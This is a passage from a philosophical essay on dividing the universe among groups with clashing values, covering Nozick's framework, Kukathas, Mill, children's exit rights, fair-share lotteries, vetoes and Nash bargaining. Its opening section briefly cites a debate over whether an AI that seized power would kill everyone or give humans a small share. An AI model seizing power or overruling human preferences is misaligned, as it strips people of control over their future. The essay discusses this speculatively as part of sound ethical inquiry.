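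### Improving the neighbours

Carlsmith calls people nice if they give some intrinsic weight to other people's preferences. Nice people help others when it requires little sacrifice, and they help on the others' own terms, which is harder than it sounds.

The difficulty came up in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares. He and Christiano were debating whether an AI that seized power would kill everyone. Christiano thought it might care about people very slightly, and that even a trillionth of the universe's resources would be enough for them to live as they liked. Soares agreed this could give people an enjoyable future if the AI cared in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. He guessed that humans with power over a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave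 it alone.

Christiano replied that if the aliens disliked the help, ordinary kind people would try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them decide things for themselves. He thought some utilitarians might "help" people in a way most would find as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. Another commenter pointed out that anyone afraid of doing harm could leave the aliens alone.

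Soares worried that the aliens' preferences might not be very consistent, so they could agree to every change and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. Suppose a powerful neighbour offers to remove their grief, then their jealousy, then their attachment to particular friends. After the first change, the aliens voting on each offer have already been altered by the previous ones. If each change leaves nine-tenths of their remaining original concerns intact, about 35% of those concerns survive ten changes (0.9¹⁰), even though nobody forced the aliens to accept any of the changes.

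Locke's arguments don't help much here. He wrote that even God "will not save men against their wills", but the aliens are willing. Proast's dissenter at least knew that someone was fining him. A group with purely parochial values would never try to change its neighbours, because it doesn't care how they turn out. The danger comes from groups that do care, and it may be greatest when they are fond of the people they are changing. Because they don't disapprove of their neighbours, they may not realise that they have something to tolerate, or that their help is interference.

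As a precaution, a kind group could tell the aliens where the whole series of changes leads and ask them before making the first one. It could also try to respect how the aliens reflect on their own values, as the commenter who favoured leaving them alone suggested. But a group that claims to know what its neighbours would want after enough reflection can use that claim to overrule what they want now, much as Proast wanted to overrule dissenters who hadn't yet considered the arguments. And some beings have no settled wishes to consult. Soares asked what someone who wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should do, and whether they should let the baby grow up. The baby can't say what kind of adult it wants to become, and it won't survive if everyone leaves it alone.

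## Do separate territories settle the conflict?

People who find their neighbours intolerable can try living somewhere else. Several writers have designed worlds in which every community has its own territory and people choose where to live. These designs have to deal with relations between communities and also with the individuals inside each one, many of whom never chose to be there.

### Nozick's framework

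The last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a world of this kind. Nozick thought no single society could be best for everyone, because people want different things and it is "impossible simultaneously and continually to realize all social and political goods" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia*, 2023).

Nozick began by supposing that you could create any world by imagining it, with yourself and other people in it. The others could then imagine worlds they liked better and leave for them. If you imagined a world where everybody waited on you, the others would soon leave. (You can't stipulate that they love waiting on you, since that would make the exercise trivial.) A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. The philosopher Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick's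 utopias are the stable worlds, and that there can be as many of them as people's tastes require.

In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. A monastery, a commune and a town with strict rules about dress can exist side by side, and people can found, join and leave them. Nozick called the arrangement that makes this possible the *framework for utopia*. He identified it with the minimal state he had defended earlier in the book, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. Its main job in the framework is to stop communities from invading each other.

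Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian:

- The *imperialist* would force everyone into one pattern of community.
- The *missionary* wants everyone to adopt his pattern, but only by persuasion.
- The *existential utopian* wants her pattern to exist somewhere. According to *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), she hopes for a viable community that is open to those who want it, and otherwise lives and lets live.

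The existential utopian's value concerns the whole but is easy to satisfy, like the wish for tigers to survive somewhere. Nozick conceded that imperialists will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Bader points out that the framework doesn't ban imperialists, who can run their own community exactly as they like and lose only the power to impose it on others. Missionaries may use their preferred means, but they too remain unsatisfied until everybody agrees with them.

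Bader argues that the framework can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but can't guarantee that it will satisfy their preferences about other people's communities. Bader therefore excludes the latter when judging whether the framework succeeds. This comes very close to assuming parochial values. Bader defends it by arguing that a utopia should be best for everybody, so only preferences that can all be satisfied together should count. If two churches each want every human being as a member, at most one can succeed, but both can have a congregation that suits its own members.

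The defence works for the two churches, but it also excludes many wishes that conflict with nobody else's. Bader rules out every wish about the whole because such wishes may conflict. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay that proposes dividing the universe into "bubbles", has a better rule for harmless wishes. A wish about the whole takes effect in bubbles where people are indifferent to it, but not where they object. Someone who wants wild flowers on every planet would get them on the planets whose owners don't care. But B cares about its arenas, so C gets nothing under this rule.

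### Where the abolitionist belongs

An abolitionist would use force against slave-owners, so she isn't a missionary, but she isn't quite an imperialist either. Imperialists want, in Nozick's words, "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community" (quoted in Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*). If four of a hundred possible patterns depend on slaves, she would forbid those four and leave people free to choose among the other 96.

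On a broad definition, an imperialist is anyone who would use force against another community for what it does. That would include the people who run Nozick's framework, since they would use force against a community that invaded its neighbours or locked its own members in. The abolitionist differs from them only in what she thinks justifies force, and they largely agree about slavery. A plantation is not a stable community, because the slaves would rather be elsewhere. By Bader's test, the slave-owner is the one whose wishes are incompatible with everyone else's. The abolitionist would still worry about people selling themselves into slavery, which Nozick allows.

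C gets much less from the framework. Nozick argued earlier in the same book that animals count for something, but a hen can't compare communities and move to a better one, and nobody is responsible for moving her under the framework.

### Three archipelagos

Later writers kept the idea of many communities but disagreed about how much government it needs. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas pictured a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined settlers spreading over empty land, with all their communities under a body called UniGov. *Stratified Utopia* (2025) keeps only people with modest wants near Earth.

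| | Who guarantees the borders | What a community may do to its members | Central power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nozick** | A minimal state | Whatever they have agreed to | Enough to stop invasions, enforce contracts and protect people who leave |
| **Kukathas** | Mostly the communities' own toleration, with a modest authority to keep the peace | Almost anything, as long as they may leave | As little as possible |
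| **Alexander** | UniGov | Whatever adults put up with, but with strict rules about children | An army, and officials inside every community |
| ***Stratified Utopia*** | Binding contracts, strong defences, or an AI that can keep its commitments | Largely left open | Enough to control what people in one region learn about another |

Kukathas built his theory on freedom of conscience. People should be able to live with others who share their beliefs, and should not have to stay with those who don't. A community may therefore be thoroughly illiberal, and may arrange marriages, refuse modern medicine or raise children without schooling. Members may leave, but nobody has to make leaving easy, and Kukathas denied that losing a great deal by leaving makes a person unfree to go. He also separated his ideal from Nozick's state. *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* (Kukathas 2012)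 discusses Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, and *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that Kukathas expressly denies it.

Alexander instead protected each person's right to leave. In one of his examples, conservative Christians found a community and have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free trip to a community that suits her better, and UniGov will destroy any community that tries to stop her. Because a child may not know that she can leave, a UniGov teacher visits every community to tell children about the others, though communities may block all other news from outside.

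*Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" to keep people near Earth from learning about the stranger worlds further out. Knowing about those worlds might make ordinary life seem trivial, and their inhabitants might offer trades or arguments that change people's values. The essay admits that this looks unjust, since people near Earth would lead worse lives by most standards of welfare without knowing it. Its remedy is to move people outwards when they die if they would approve on reflection, so someone who believes that death should be final would stay dead.

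The essay also settles some moral questions before it draws the borders. Its innermost region is today's world "without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty", so nobody there can choose to run a factory farm. The author concedes that he has no good answer for someone whose only aim is to have no suffering on Earth, though he thinks such values are rare. He considers disputed holy sites a more common problem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Giving either group a galaxy elsewhere doesn't resolve this dispute, because both need the same site.

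### Mill's conditions

The idea that distance and a way out can make an objectionable community acceptable is much older. John Stuart Mill discussed the Mormons, who had settled in Utah, in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that polygamy violated the principle of liberty because it chained one half of the community and freed the other half from obligations in return. But he opposed a proposal to send an expedition to civilise them, and he gave several conditions under which outsiders should stay away:

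- The Mormons had left the places where people objected to them and settled in a remote one.
- They must not attack other nations.
- They must allow "perfect freedom of departure to those who are dissatisfied with their ways".
- Those who suffered under the community's laws had not asked outsiders for help.

Opponents could still send missionaries, and could argue against the doctrine at home. In Nozick's terms, Mill was telling the imperialists to become missionaries.

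Two of Mill's assumptions now look doubtful. He wrote that the Mormons were the first to make the land habitable, but Ute, Shoshone and other peoples already lived there. Separate territories require empty land, and settlers on Earth have often claimed that land was empty when it wasn't. Mill also argued that polygamy was as voluntary for the women in it as any other form of marriage. Ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women*, he argued that ordinary marriage was not very voluntary for women, since custom and law left most of them few other ways to live.

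A community can also easily exploit Mill's last condition. If outsiders may act only when someone inside asks for help, a ruler can keep them out by preventing anyone from asking. C's objection would fail this condition however badly B treated its animals, because animals cannot ask for help.

### Children

Children are the hardest case for a theory that relies on people choosing their communities. Nozick wrote that "in some way it must be ensured" that children learn about the range of alternatives, but he did not say how.

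American judges faced a version of this question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed that high school would draw them away from God and from the community. A local court fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It held that another year or two of school would do little for children who were learning to farm, and might endanger the survival of the Amish way of life. It found no evidence that those who left the Amish became a burden on anyone.

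Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had testified. She said that her own faith opposed high school, and he accepted the decision in her case. For the other two, he wanted a court to find out whether they agreed with their fathers, since the children's futures were at stake. The majority answered that the state had prosecuted the parents for breaking a school law and had never claimed that the parents were overriding their children's wishes.

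Schooling that would make it practical for an Amish teenager to leave might also make her want to leave, so the state could not widen her choices without also affecting her community. But a community can survive many departures. If couples have six children and 60% of the children leave, 2.4 remain for every two parents, and the community still grows. If couples have two children, even a small loss shrinks it. Whether schooling would destroy a way of life depends on how many people would keep it after learning about the alternatives. If almost no one would, it is hard to believe that the children had been content for good reasons.

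The blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* argues against compulsory schooling in Nozick's framework. Communities have to trade with outsiders to pay for things like hospital treatment, so they will teach their children useful skills, and trade will bring news of other ways to live. Children who still don't get a basic education could sue their parents or the community's leaders when they grow up.

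This might work for a village that depends on trade with its neighbors. A community with its own galaxy wouldn't need to trade with anyone, so it could leave its children ignorant without suffering for it. Someone who grew up there without learning that courts exist would also be unlikely to sue.

### Those who could leave but don't

Susan Moller Okin thought that the right to leave a community helps women least, although they often need it most. In "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she pointed to communities that give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off young, make divorce harder for wives than for husbands, and teach girls that they rank below men. A woman raised this way may have no money or trade, may lose her children if she leaves, and may find leaving unthinkable.

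Okin also argued that many women have good reasons to stay, because they love their families, religion and language and object only to how the community treats women. If their only remedy is to leave, they must choose between fair treatment and everything else they value, while their brothers can have both. Staying can also be more practical. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) observes that it often makes more sense to push a large and successful group slightly towards one's own view than to build a new one, because large groups have advantages that new ones lack.

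People who can't leave also have less influence at home. If a community's young men can find work elsewhere, its leaders have a reason to keep them happy, but the leaders can ignore wives who would lose their children by going. Those who stay can lose further influence when others leave. Suppose 40 of a community's 100 adults want to relax a harsh rule. If the 30 who can move do so, the other ten make up only one in seven of the remaining adults, and the rule is even less likely to change.

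All this makes it difficult for C to tell from outside whether a domain is a success, even if nobody ever leaves it. Nozick's imagined worlds are stable because everyone in them likes them best, but Bader notes that real communities can also be stable because moving is expensive, because people wrongly believe that a better community wouldn't last, or because they lack the willpower to leave. He thinks a state that did more than Nozick's, for example by reducing the cost of moving, might bring people closer to utopia.

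### Minds that cannot leave

Some minds could never leave by themselves, however old they grew. B's animals can't ask to leave the arena, and a digital mind that runs only on its owner's computers can't leave unless someone transfers it.

Other minds might be able to leave but never want to. In Nozick's thought experiment, you were not allowed to imagine companions who love waiting on you, but a galaxy owner who could design minds could create a million servants who wanted only to serve him. He could then open his borders and lose none of them. Bader shows that the argument from utopia gives no grounds for objecting to this, because its only test is whether people's preferences match their community at present, regardless of where those preferences came from. A community could also pass this test by brainwashing its members or killing everyone who is dissatisfied. Nozick's theory of rights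 forbids killing, but he meant the argument from utopia to work independently of that theory.

The owner might add that he owns what he makes. Nozick examined this claim when discussing why parents don't own their children. He took Locke's main answer to be that parents neither control nor understand the whole process that produces a child. Nozick objected that, by this standard, people who plant and water seeds wouldn't own the trees that grow. The standard has a worse result for designed minds, because an engineer who did understand and control the whole process would own the resulting mind. Locke couldn't reply that nobody can own a person, since he believed that God made us all and therefore owns us. Unlike Locke, anyone who wants to protect designed minds will have to say that something about persons prevents their makers from owning them.

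*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* adds the case of a mind that would rather not exist. The essay considers it torture for someone fond of that mind to spend their share on keeping it in existence when it has no power to refuse. Moving to another territory would not help the mind, because it would still exist.

One could try to protect those who can't leave by giving them their own territories. The essay gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice thinks that a person matters ten times as much as a chicken, and Bob thinks that they matter equally. If Alice divides the universe, each person gets 10/22 of it and each chicken 1/22, so the chickens get about 9% between them. If Bob divides it, they get half. The essay's method of combining the two views gives the chickens about 35%. But this works only because the chickens have no say in who matters. If they had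 a say and cared only about chickens, the same method would give them everything.

So somebody has to decide whether hens count before anyone can draw the borders, even though separate territories were supposed to let each group decide this for itself.

### The right to leave is a rule for everyone

Guaranteeing a right to leave imposes a common minimum standard, because the right binds every domain, whatever its owner values. The standard is also demanding, because somebody has to tell the inhabitants about the right, get them out safely, and deal with owners who refuse to let them go.

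People who leave a community also need somewhere that will take them in. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* includes a satirical story about a society in which everyone owns a share in everyone else. Young people who don't want to join are free to leave for Mars, but no settlement there has survived for more than six months. A right to leave is similarly of little use if every domain may refuse newcomers. Alexander's UniGov avoids this by running a neutral capital for people who have nowhere else to go, which means that some land can't belong to any of the communities.

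A settlement would then have to specify whether people who leave a group take part of its share with them. Suppose B has 300 members and 30% of the world, and 100 of them leave. If B keeps its whole share, each remaining member's portion rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, so B gains by driving people out. If the leavers take their portions with them, B falls to 20%, which gives it a strong reason to stop people from leaving. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* prefers the second rule, since the size of a bubble depends on the people who have a stake in it. Under that rule, a group can lose part of its share whenever members leave, so the settlement can't promise that every group will keep its share.

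Some groups will reject a right to leave on principle. A sect may believe that those who leave will suffer forever, or that members owe it a lifetime of service. Even Nozick's own arguments lead to different conclusions about whether a promise to stay is binding. If a man signs a contract to remain in a community for 30 years and changes his mind after five, Nozick's theory of rights allows the community to hold him to it. Nozick's argument from utopia, as Bader reads it, implies that the man should be free to go because he no longer thinks the community is the best one for him.

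According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in his later work that a society should enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. But someone who accepts even one rule for every domain can't dismiss C's proposed ban on arenas merely because it would bind B against B's will. They need a reason to include that rule and leave out the ban.

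### Is the enforcer the greater danger?

Kukathas would answer that a power able to enforce such rules is more dangerous than the communities it would restrain. He accepted that some communities would treat their members badly, children included. Some of his islands might resemble the territories that Stephen Douglas wanted to leave to their settlers. But he saw no reason to expect those running a central power to be wiser or kinder than everyone else, and their mistakes would affect every community. For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, and many of them believed they were rescuing the children from neglect.

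The list of rules could also grow. Once a body can forbid slavery in every territory, each group that cares about what happens beyond its own territory has a reason to try to take control of that body and add its own cause to the list.

Suppose there are a hundred communities, and each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of adopting some cruel practice. On average, ten will. If instead a central power forbids the practice, but has a 5% chance of falling into the hands of people who impose it on everyone, the average drops to five. But with separate communities there is practically always somewhere to flee to, while under the central power there is a 5% chance of having nowhere to go. People will therefore choose the central power if they want as few victims as possible, and Kukathas's islands if they most fear a world without a refuge.

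Kukathas's argument is strongest when communities are small compared with the state that would oversee them. In a divided universe, a domain could be a galaxy, and whoever ruled it would have more power over its inhabitants than any government in history. If concentrated power is the danger, the inhabitants have as much to fear from their own ruler as from a distant central government. A central power might also be more restrained than Kukathas feared. *Exit Voice and Empire* notes that empires, which always rule over several peoples, were sometimes remarkably tolerant of those peoples' customs. But their subjects had little protection if the next emperor was less tolerant.

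It may not be possible to postpone this choice. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that a division could last if territory is much easier to defend than to capture. But defences strong enough to protect a peaceful community from conquest would also keep rescuers out of a domain that holds people captive. No central power could force open a closed domain, so a right to leave would have to be built into each domain before its owners set out.

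## How could a settlement give weight to values about the whole?

If owners can close their domains for good, then before setting out, the groups have to decide how much weight to give C's objection to B's arenas. As before, A holds 60% of the universe and builds observatories, B holds 30% and builds arenas where animals fight, and C holds 10% and builds animal sanctuaries. C values the arenas at −5, so a plain division leaves it at −1.40, worse off than in an empty universe. The groups could draw lots for control of everything, agree on rules for every domain, or bargain.

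### Drawing lots for the whole

In a lottery over the whole, the winner decides what happens everywhere. A would have a 60% chance of winning, B 30% and C 10%. Christiano mentioned lotteries in his post on strategy-stealing as a way for groups to concentrate their influence.

A lottery suits all-or-nothing values. If C cared only about a universe made up entirely of sanctuaries, it would have no chance under a division but a 10% chance under the lottery. If C only wanted there to be no arenas anywhere, the lottery would give it a 70% chance, because A has no interest in building arenas either.

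But the aversive C from the original example gains nothing, since its expected utility is still −1.40. Its utility adds up across domains, so a 30% chance of arenas everywhere is as bad for it as arenas in 30% of the universe for certain.

Groups that want a limited amount would do worse in a lottery. People who only want tigers to survive somewhere can be sure of it if they own a suitable forest, but in a lottery they would have to win or hope that the winner liked tigers. Groups that want more could gamble among themselves, without making everyone else take part. For example, two groups with a tenth each could toss a coin for the combined fifth, which would give a group that wanted to build one enormous structure a 50% chance of having enough matter. But someone who wants to rid the whole universe of arenas needs everyone to take part, including B.

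The draw also has to cover everything at once. If the groups drew separately for each of ten regions, the chance that B won none of them would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and with thousands of regions the result would be much like an ordinary division. A single draw gives all-or-nothing groups a chance to get what they want, but it also creates a 30% chance that B governs every inhabitant of the universe, in which case a right to leave would be worth little because there would be nowhere else to go.

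### Fair shares in public decisions

Economists have studied lotteries like this for choices that have the same outcome for everyone. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005), in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, assumed that each person either likes or dislikes each possible outcome. A rule then picks a lottery over the outcomes, or divides time between them, and a person's utility is how often she gets an outcome she likes. One test of fairness is whether each of n people gets a utility of at least 1/n.

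*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives each person an equal share of the power to decide. It extends this idea to groups, so that if 10% of people have identical preferences, they should like the outcome at least 10% of the time. People get a proportional say over everything, whereas share-preserving pluralism offers them full control of a part.

People can often get more than this minimum if they back outcomes that others also like. Suppose that, of ten people, six like observatories, three like arenas and one likes sanctuaries, and everyone except the three arena-lovers also likes parkland. Under one of the rules in *Fair mixing*, each person puts her tenth of the probability on whichever outcome she likes that has the most supporters. Seven people choose parkland and three choose arenas. The sanctuary-lover now likes the outcome 70% of the time instead of 10%, and the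 six observatory-lovers like it 70% of the time instead of 60%.

Another rule in the same paper maximizes the lowest utility. It would divide the probability equally between parkland and arenas, because it treats people with identical preferences as one person. That makes sense for something everybody needs, such as a training course, but it would remove most of the advantage A gets from its numbers.

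Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule can be efficient, give nobody a reason to lie, and guarantee each person her 1/n. In *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (2015), Duddy argued that their 2005 fairness criterion allows some unfair rules. He proposed instead that every subgroup should have a fair probability that at least one member will like the outcome. A rule can meet this condition while being efficient, treating people equally and giving nobody a reason to lie only if there are at most four people or at most three possible outcomes.

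Likes and dislikes are also too crude to express C's objection to arenas. C dislikes both observatories and arenas in that it prefers sanctuaries to either, but it would readily accept observatories. If sanctuaries came up 10% of the time, C would have its fair share even if arenas came up the other 90%.

Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, allowed for stronger and weaker preferences, and for several decisions at once. In their example, Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian. If they only have to choose a restaurant, one of them will be disappointed, but if they also have to choose a film, Alice can choose the restaurant and Bob the film. In a group of n people, a person's proportional share is 1/n of what she would get if she made every decision herself. When decisions are indivisible, no method can always give everyone this share, so the paper considers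 weaker standards. One is that each person would reach her share if she could change a single decision in her favour. People can meet this standard by taking turns to decide one issue at a time. A lottery can give everybody the full share in expectation, though some people may end up with less.

Turn-taking could help C. Suppose that ten delegates, six from A, three from B and one from C, take turns in random order to settle a list of rules for the whole universe. C's delegate and B's three care most about whether to allow arenas, while A's six have other priorities. C's delegate has a one-in-four chance of choosing before any of B's. That is much better than C's one-in-ten chance of winning the whole universe, because C no longer has to win control of things it doesn't care about.

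The guarantee is less useful to C, since Conitzer and colleagues assume that no outcome has a negative value. One could move C's scale up so that a universe of arenas counts as zero, but then C's proportional share would be equivalent to −4.40 on the original scale, which the division already exceeds. The result also depends on who writes the list of issues. An inquisitor, for example, would want to add whether heretics may worship. Issues can also conflict, as a ban on arenas does with a promise of complete control over one's own domain. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) considers accept-or-reject decisions with constraints of this kind, and identifies both limits to proportionality and further ways to achieve it.

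### Who chooses the common floor?

The groups could instead agree on a common floor, such as a ban on arenas in every domain. B would then build racetracks, which are worth 0.8 to B and 0 to C. B's value would fall from 0.30 to 0.24, A's would stay at 0.60, and C's would rise from −1.40 to 0.10, which is exactly its proportional share.

B loses 0.06 from the ban and C gains 1.50, but this doesn't show that the ban is an improvement overall, because each group has its own scale and a point may not mean as much to B as it does to C. B's loss is also small only because B has a close substitute for the arenas. If the arenas were the centre of B's religion and nothing else was worth anything to B, the ban would reduce its utility from 0.30 to 0. B would then have the same complaint that C had at the start, that it had kept its whole share and got no value from it.

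Suppose the groups add up the numbers anyway. If C values arenas at −a, C gains 0.30a from a ban and B loses 0.06, so the ban goes ahead when a is more than 0.2. The sum would be the same if B's people sang hymns that C couldn't stand, and would settle for another religion that they valued at 0.8. A group could then get more things banned by becoming disgusted by more things, while a group that had learned to tolerate its neighbours would get less. Rawls refused to give weight to strong feelings partly for this reason.

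A vote weighted by shares would leave the matter to A, which has a majority and no opinion about arenas. A might ban them as a favour to C or allow them as a favour to B. Forethought points out that a majority could also ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If A found sanctuaries faintly ugly and valued them at −0.01, it would gain only 0.001 from closing them, while C could lose everything it has.

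If every group had a veto over what anyone does, C could protect itself, but every other group could use its veto too. Suppose each group objects to a random 5% of all possible ways to use land. With ten groups, about 60% of uses would remain allowed, and with a hundred groups, fewer than 1%. If a ban instead required everyone's consent, B could keep its arenas, and a single slave-owning group could keep slavery.

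A more promising idea is to ration the vetoes. According to *Fair mixing*, the group version of the fair share is related to what Moulin had earlier called the *proportional veto principle*. Roughly, a group should be able to block a fraction of the possible outcomes proportional to its size. If there were twenty possible uses of land and ten vetoes, with six for A, three for B and one for C, then C would veto arenas, and at least ten uses would remain. Even if C were disgusted by everything, it would still have only one veto.

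The groups would then argue about what counts as one use. If fights between bears and fights between wolves are separate uses, C can stop only one of them. If all keeping of animals counts as one use, C can't ban the arenas without closing its own sanctuaries. The number of vetoes also doesn't depend on how serious the wrongs are. An abolitionist would want to end slavery because of what it does to slaves, even if her group had already used its veto on something else. Slaves could be given their own vetoes, and trustees could use vetoes on behalf of animals. But B would object to the trustees for the same reason that it sees nothing wrong with the arenas.

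### What happens if the talks fail

The groups might prefer to bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining problems, which is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains. A gain is the difference between what someone gets from the agreement and what she would get at the *failure point*, where the talks have broken down. (Economists usually call it the disagreement point.)

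Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a version with unequal weights. Their bargainers are the moral theories that an undecided person finds plausible, and each theory's weight is how likely she thinks it is to be true. If we use groups and shares instead, the three groups should maximise

(u_A − d_A)^0.6 × (u_B − d_B)^0.3 × (u_C − d_C)^0.1

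where u is a group's utility from the agreement and d its utility at the failure point. No group will accept less than its d.

This avoids the problem of comparing one group's points with another's. If C multiplies all its numbers by ten, the product rises by the same factor for every possible agreement, so the same agreement still has the highest product. C therefore gains nothing by claiming to feel everything ten times as strongly, though it may still gain by lying about which outcomes it likes. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin found that such lies could benefit the liar even in their simple model of likes and dislikes.

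The result depends heavily on the failure point. Suppose B and C are negotiating over f, the fraction of B's domain that will switch from arenas to racetracks. A doesn't care about f, so we can leave A out. B gets 0.30 − 0.06f and C gets −1.40 + 1.50f.

- If failure means that each group does as it likes in its own domain, B starts from 0.30. Any switch would leave it worse off, so f = 0 and all the arenas stay.
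- If failure means that each side gets its worst result within this range, B starts from 0.24 and C from −1.40. Then f = 1/4, which leaves B with 0.285 and C with −1.025.
- If failure means a war that leaves the universe empty, both start from 0. C won't sign anything that leaves it below 0, and B has a lot to lose. Then f = 1, and all the arenas close.

The groups have the same values and weights in all three cases. The middle result matches the one-in-four chance that C's delegate had when the delegates took turns. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved that with two options and this failure point, the Nash solution is the same as a lottery in which each side decides with a probability equal to its weight. C has a quarter of B and C's combined weight, so its chance is one in four.

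Greaves and Cotton-Barratt saw no obvious fact about what would happen if talks between moral theories inside one person's head failed. They considered candidates including the worst point for each theory, a random choice of which theory decides, and doing nothing. Choosing at random who decides for the whole universe would give B 0.30 and C −1.40, the same as the division, so it would also protect the arenas. Talks between groups, unlike those between theories, really can fail, and each group can try to influence what happens then.

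If failing to agree just leaves the division in place, C has to offer B something, such as land in exchange for restraint. An extra 7.5% of the universe would be enough to compensate B, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. C could give up that much, which is three-quarters of its land, and still rise from −1.40 to 0.025.

### Agreements that suit everyone

Proportional shares can be wasted even without a war, if people use them to work against each other. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine that Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and another that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Buying bed nets against malaria would have been better according to both theories. But if half the money were set aside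 for each theory, spending that half on the theory's own programme would still be better by its standards, whatever the other half was spent on. Two groups with these values and equal shares would be in the same position.

Splitting control can also be worse than doing nothing. In another of their examples, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. A rescuer is unsure whether to follow a theory that counts all the animals equally or one that counts a giraffe for more than a canary. She has time to block only one shaft completely, which would save every animal in it. If she blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive, but if she partly blocks both, the debris worsens the flood and all the animals die. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that she should choose as if representatives of the theories were bargaining.

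Bargainers do best when some option suits several of them. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, two theories each value their own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a third option at 0.7. If both get 0 when bargaining fails, the Nash solution is the third option unless one theory has more than 70% of the weight.

Parkland could play this role for A, B and C. If each values parkland at 0.7, a universe of parkland would give A 0.10 more than the division does, B 0.40 more and C 2.10 more. A gains the least and can therefore hold out for more. The Nash solution uses about 26% of the universe for A's observatories and the rest for parkland, so A gets 0.78 and B and C get 0.52 each.

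| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division without common rules | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.40 |
| Lottery over the whole (expected) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.40 |
| One-in-four chance of a ban on arenas (expected) | 0.60 | 0.285 | −1.025 |
| Ban on arenas | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Nash solution with parkland available | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In its August 2025 essay, Forethought is hopeful about agreements between groups that want different things. Much as in *Stratified Utopia*, a majority with common-sense values could have the Milky Way and a minority of total utilitarians could have all other reachable galaxies, so each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also gain by trading if they value different kinds of star system, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk.

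One piece of land can sometimes serve two values at once. Forethought gives the example of a society whose members are very blissful and very wise, which would please both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. A minority who care about digital minds could also bargain for better treatment of them if the majority would lose little by agreeing. Superintelligent AI might make such deals easier by searching for them and making contracts that nobody can break.

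The prospects are much worse when both sides always want more. Suppose each of two groups values its own favourite use of land at 1 and the other's at 0. A shared use improves on dividing the land only if its values to the two groups add up to more than 1. The blissful and wise society might be worth 0.9 to each side. But two groups that both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which kind of mind feels the most pleasure per kilogram of matter, and any compromise might be worth almost nothing to either. Similar values can even make trade harder. Forethought notes that people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

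B and C also want as much as possible, but C's objection leaves room for a deal, because B loses only 0.2 and C gains 5 when a unit of land switches from arenas to racetracks. The deal depends on B having a good substitute for arenas, so C's chances would be poor if B loved only arenas.

The outcome also depends on when people bargain. Forethought suggests that if everyone bargained today, many people might get most of what they want just by becoming comfortable. Once they were very rich, they would want more and more of something and be harder to satisfy. And if only a few people held power at the time of the bargain, most of the world's values might not be represented.

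### Threats

A group can also gain by deliberately making the failure point worse for someone else. Forethought describes a person who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Whether or not the victim of the threat gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed.

Suppose B actually prefers racetracks, which it values at 1, to arenas, which it values at 0.8. Left alone, it builds racetracks, and C has a utility of 0.10. B then learns how much C dislikes arenas and threatens to build them. Carrying out the threat would lower B's utility by 0.06 and C's by 1.50, so C might well hand over most of its land to prevent it.

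An outsider could easily mistake this for C compensating genuine arena-lovers for giving up arenas. In both cases C gives up land and B builds racetracks. The cases differ in what B would have done if C hadn't cared. A fair failure point would be what each group would do if it ignored how the others felt, but only B knows for certain what it would do, and it has a strong incentive to claim that it has always loved arenas.

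In a more extreme example from Christiano, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the majority has no way to copy this strategy. In Nash's terms, the threat moves the failure point from shares of 99% and 1% to nothing for anyone. If both sides then have equal weight, the Nash solution gives each half. If their weights match their original shares, the minority still gets only 1%, but blackmailers have no reason to accept those weights.

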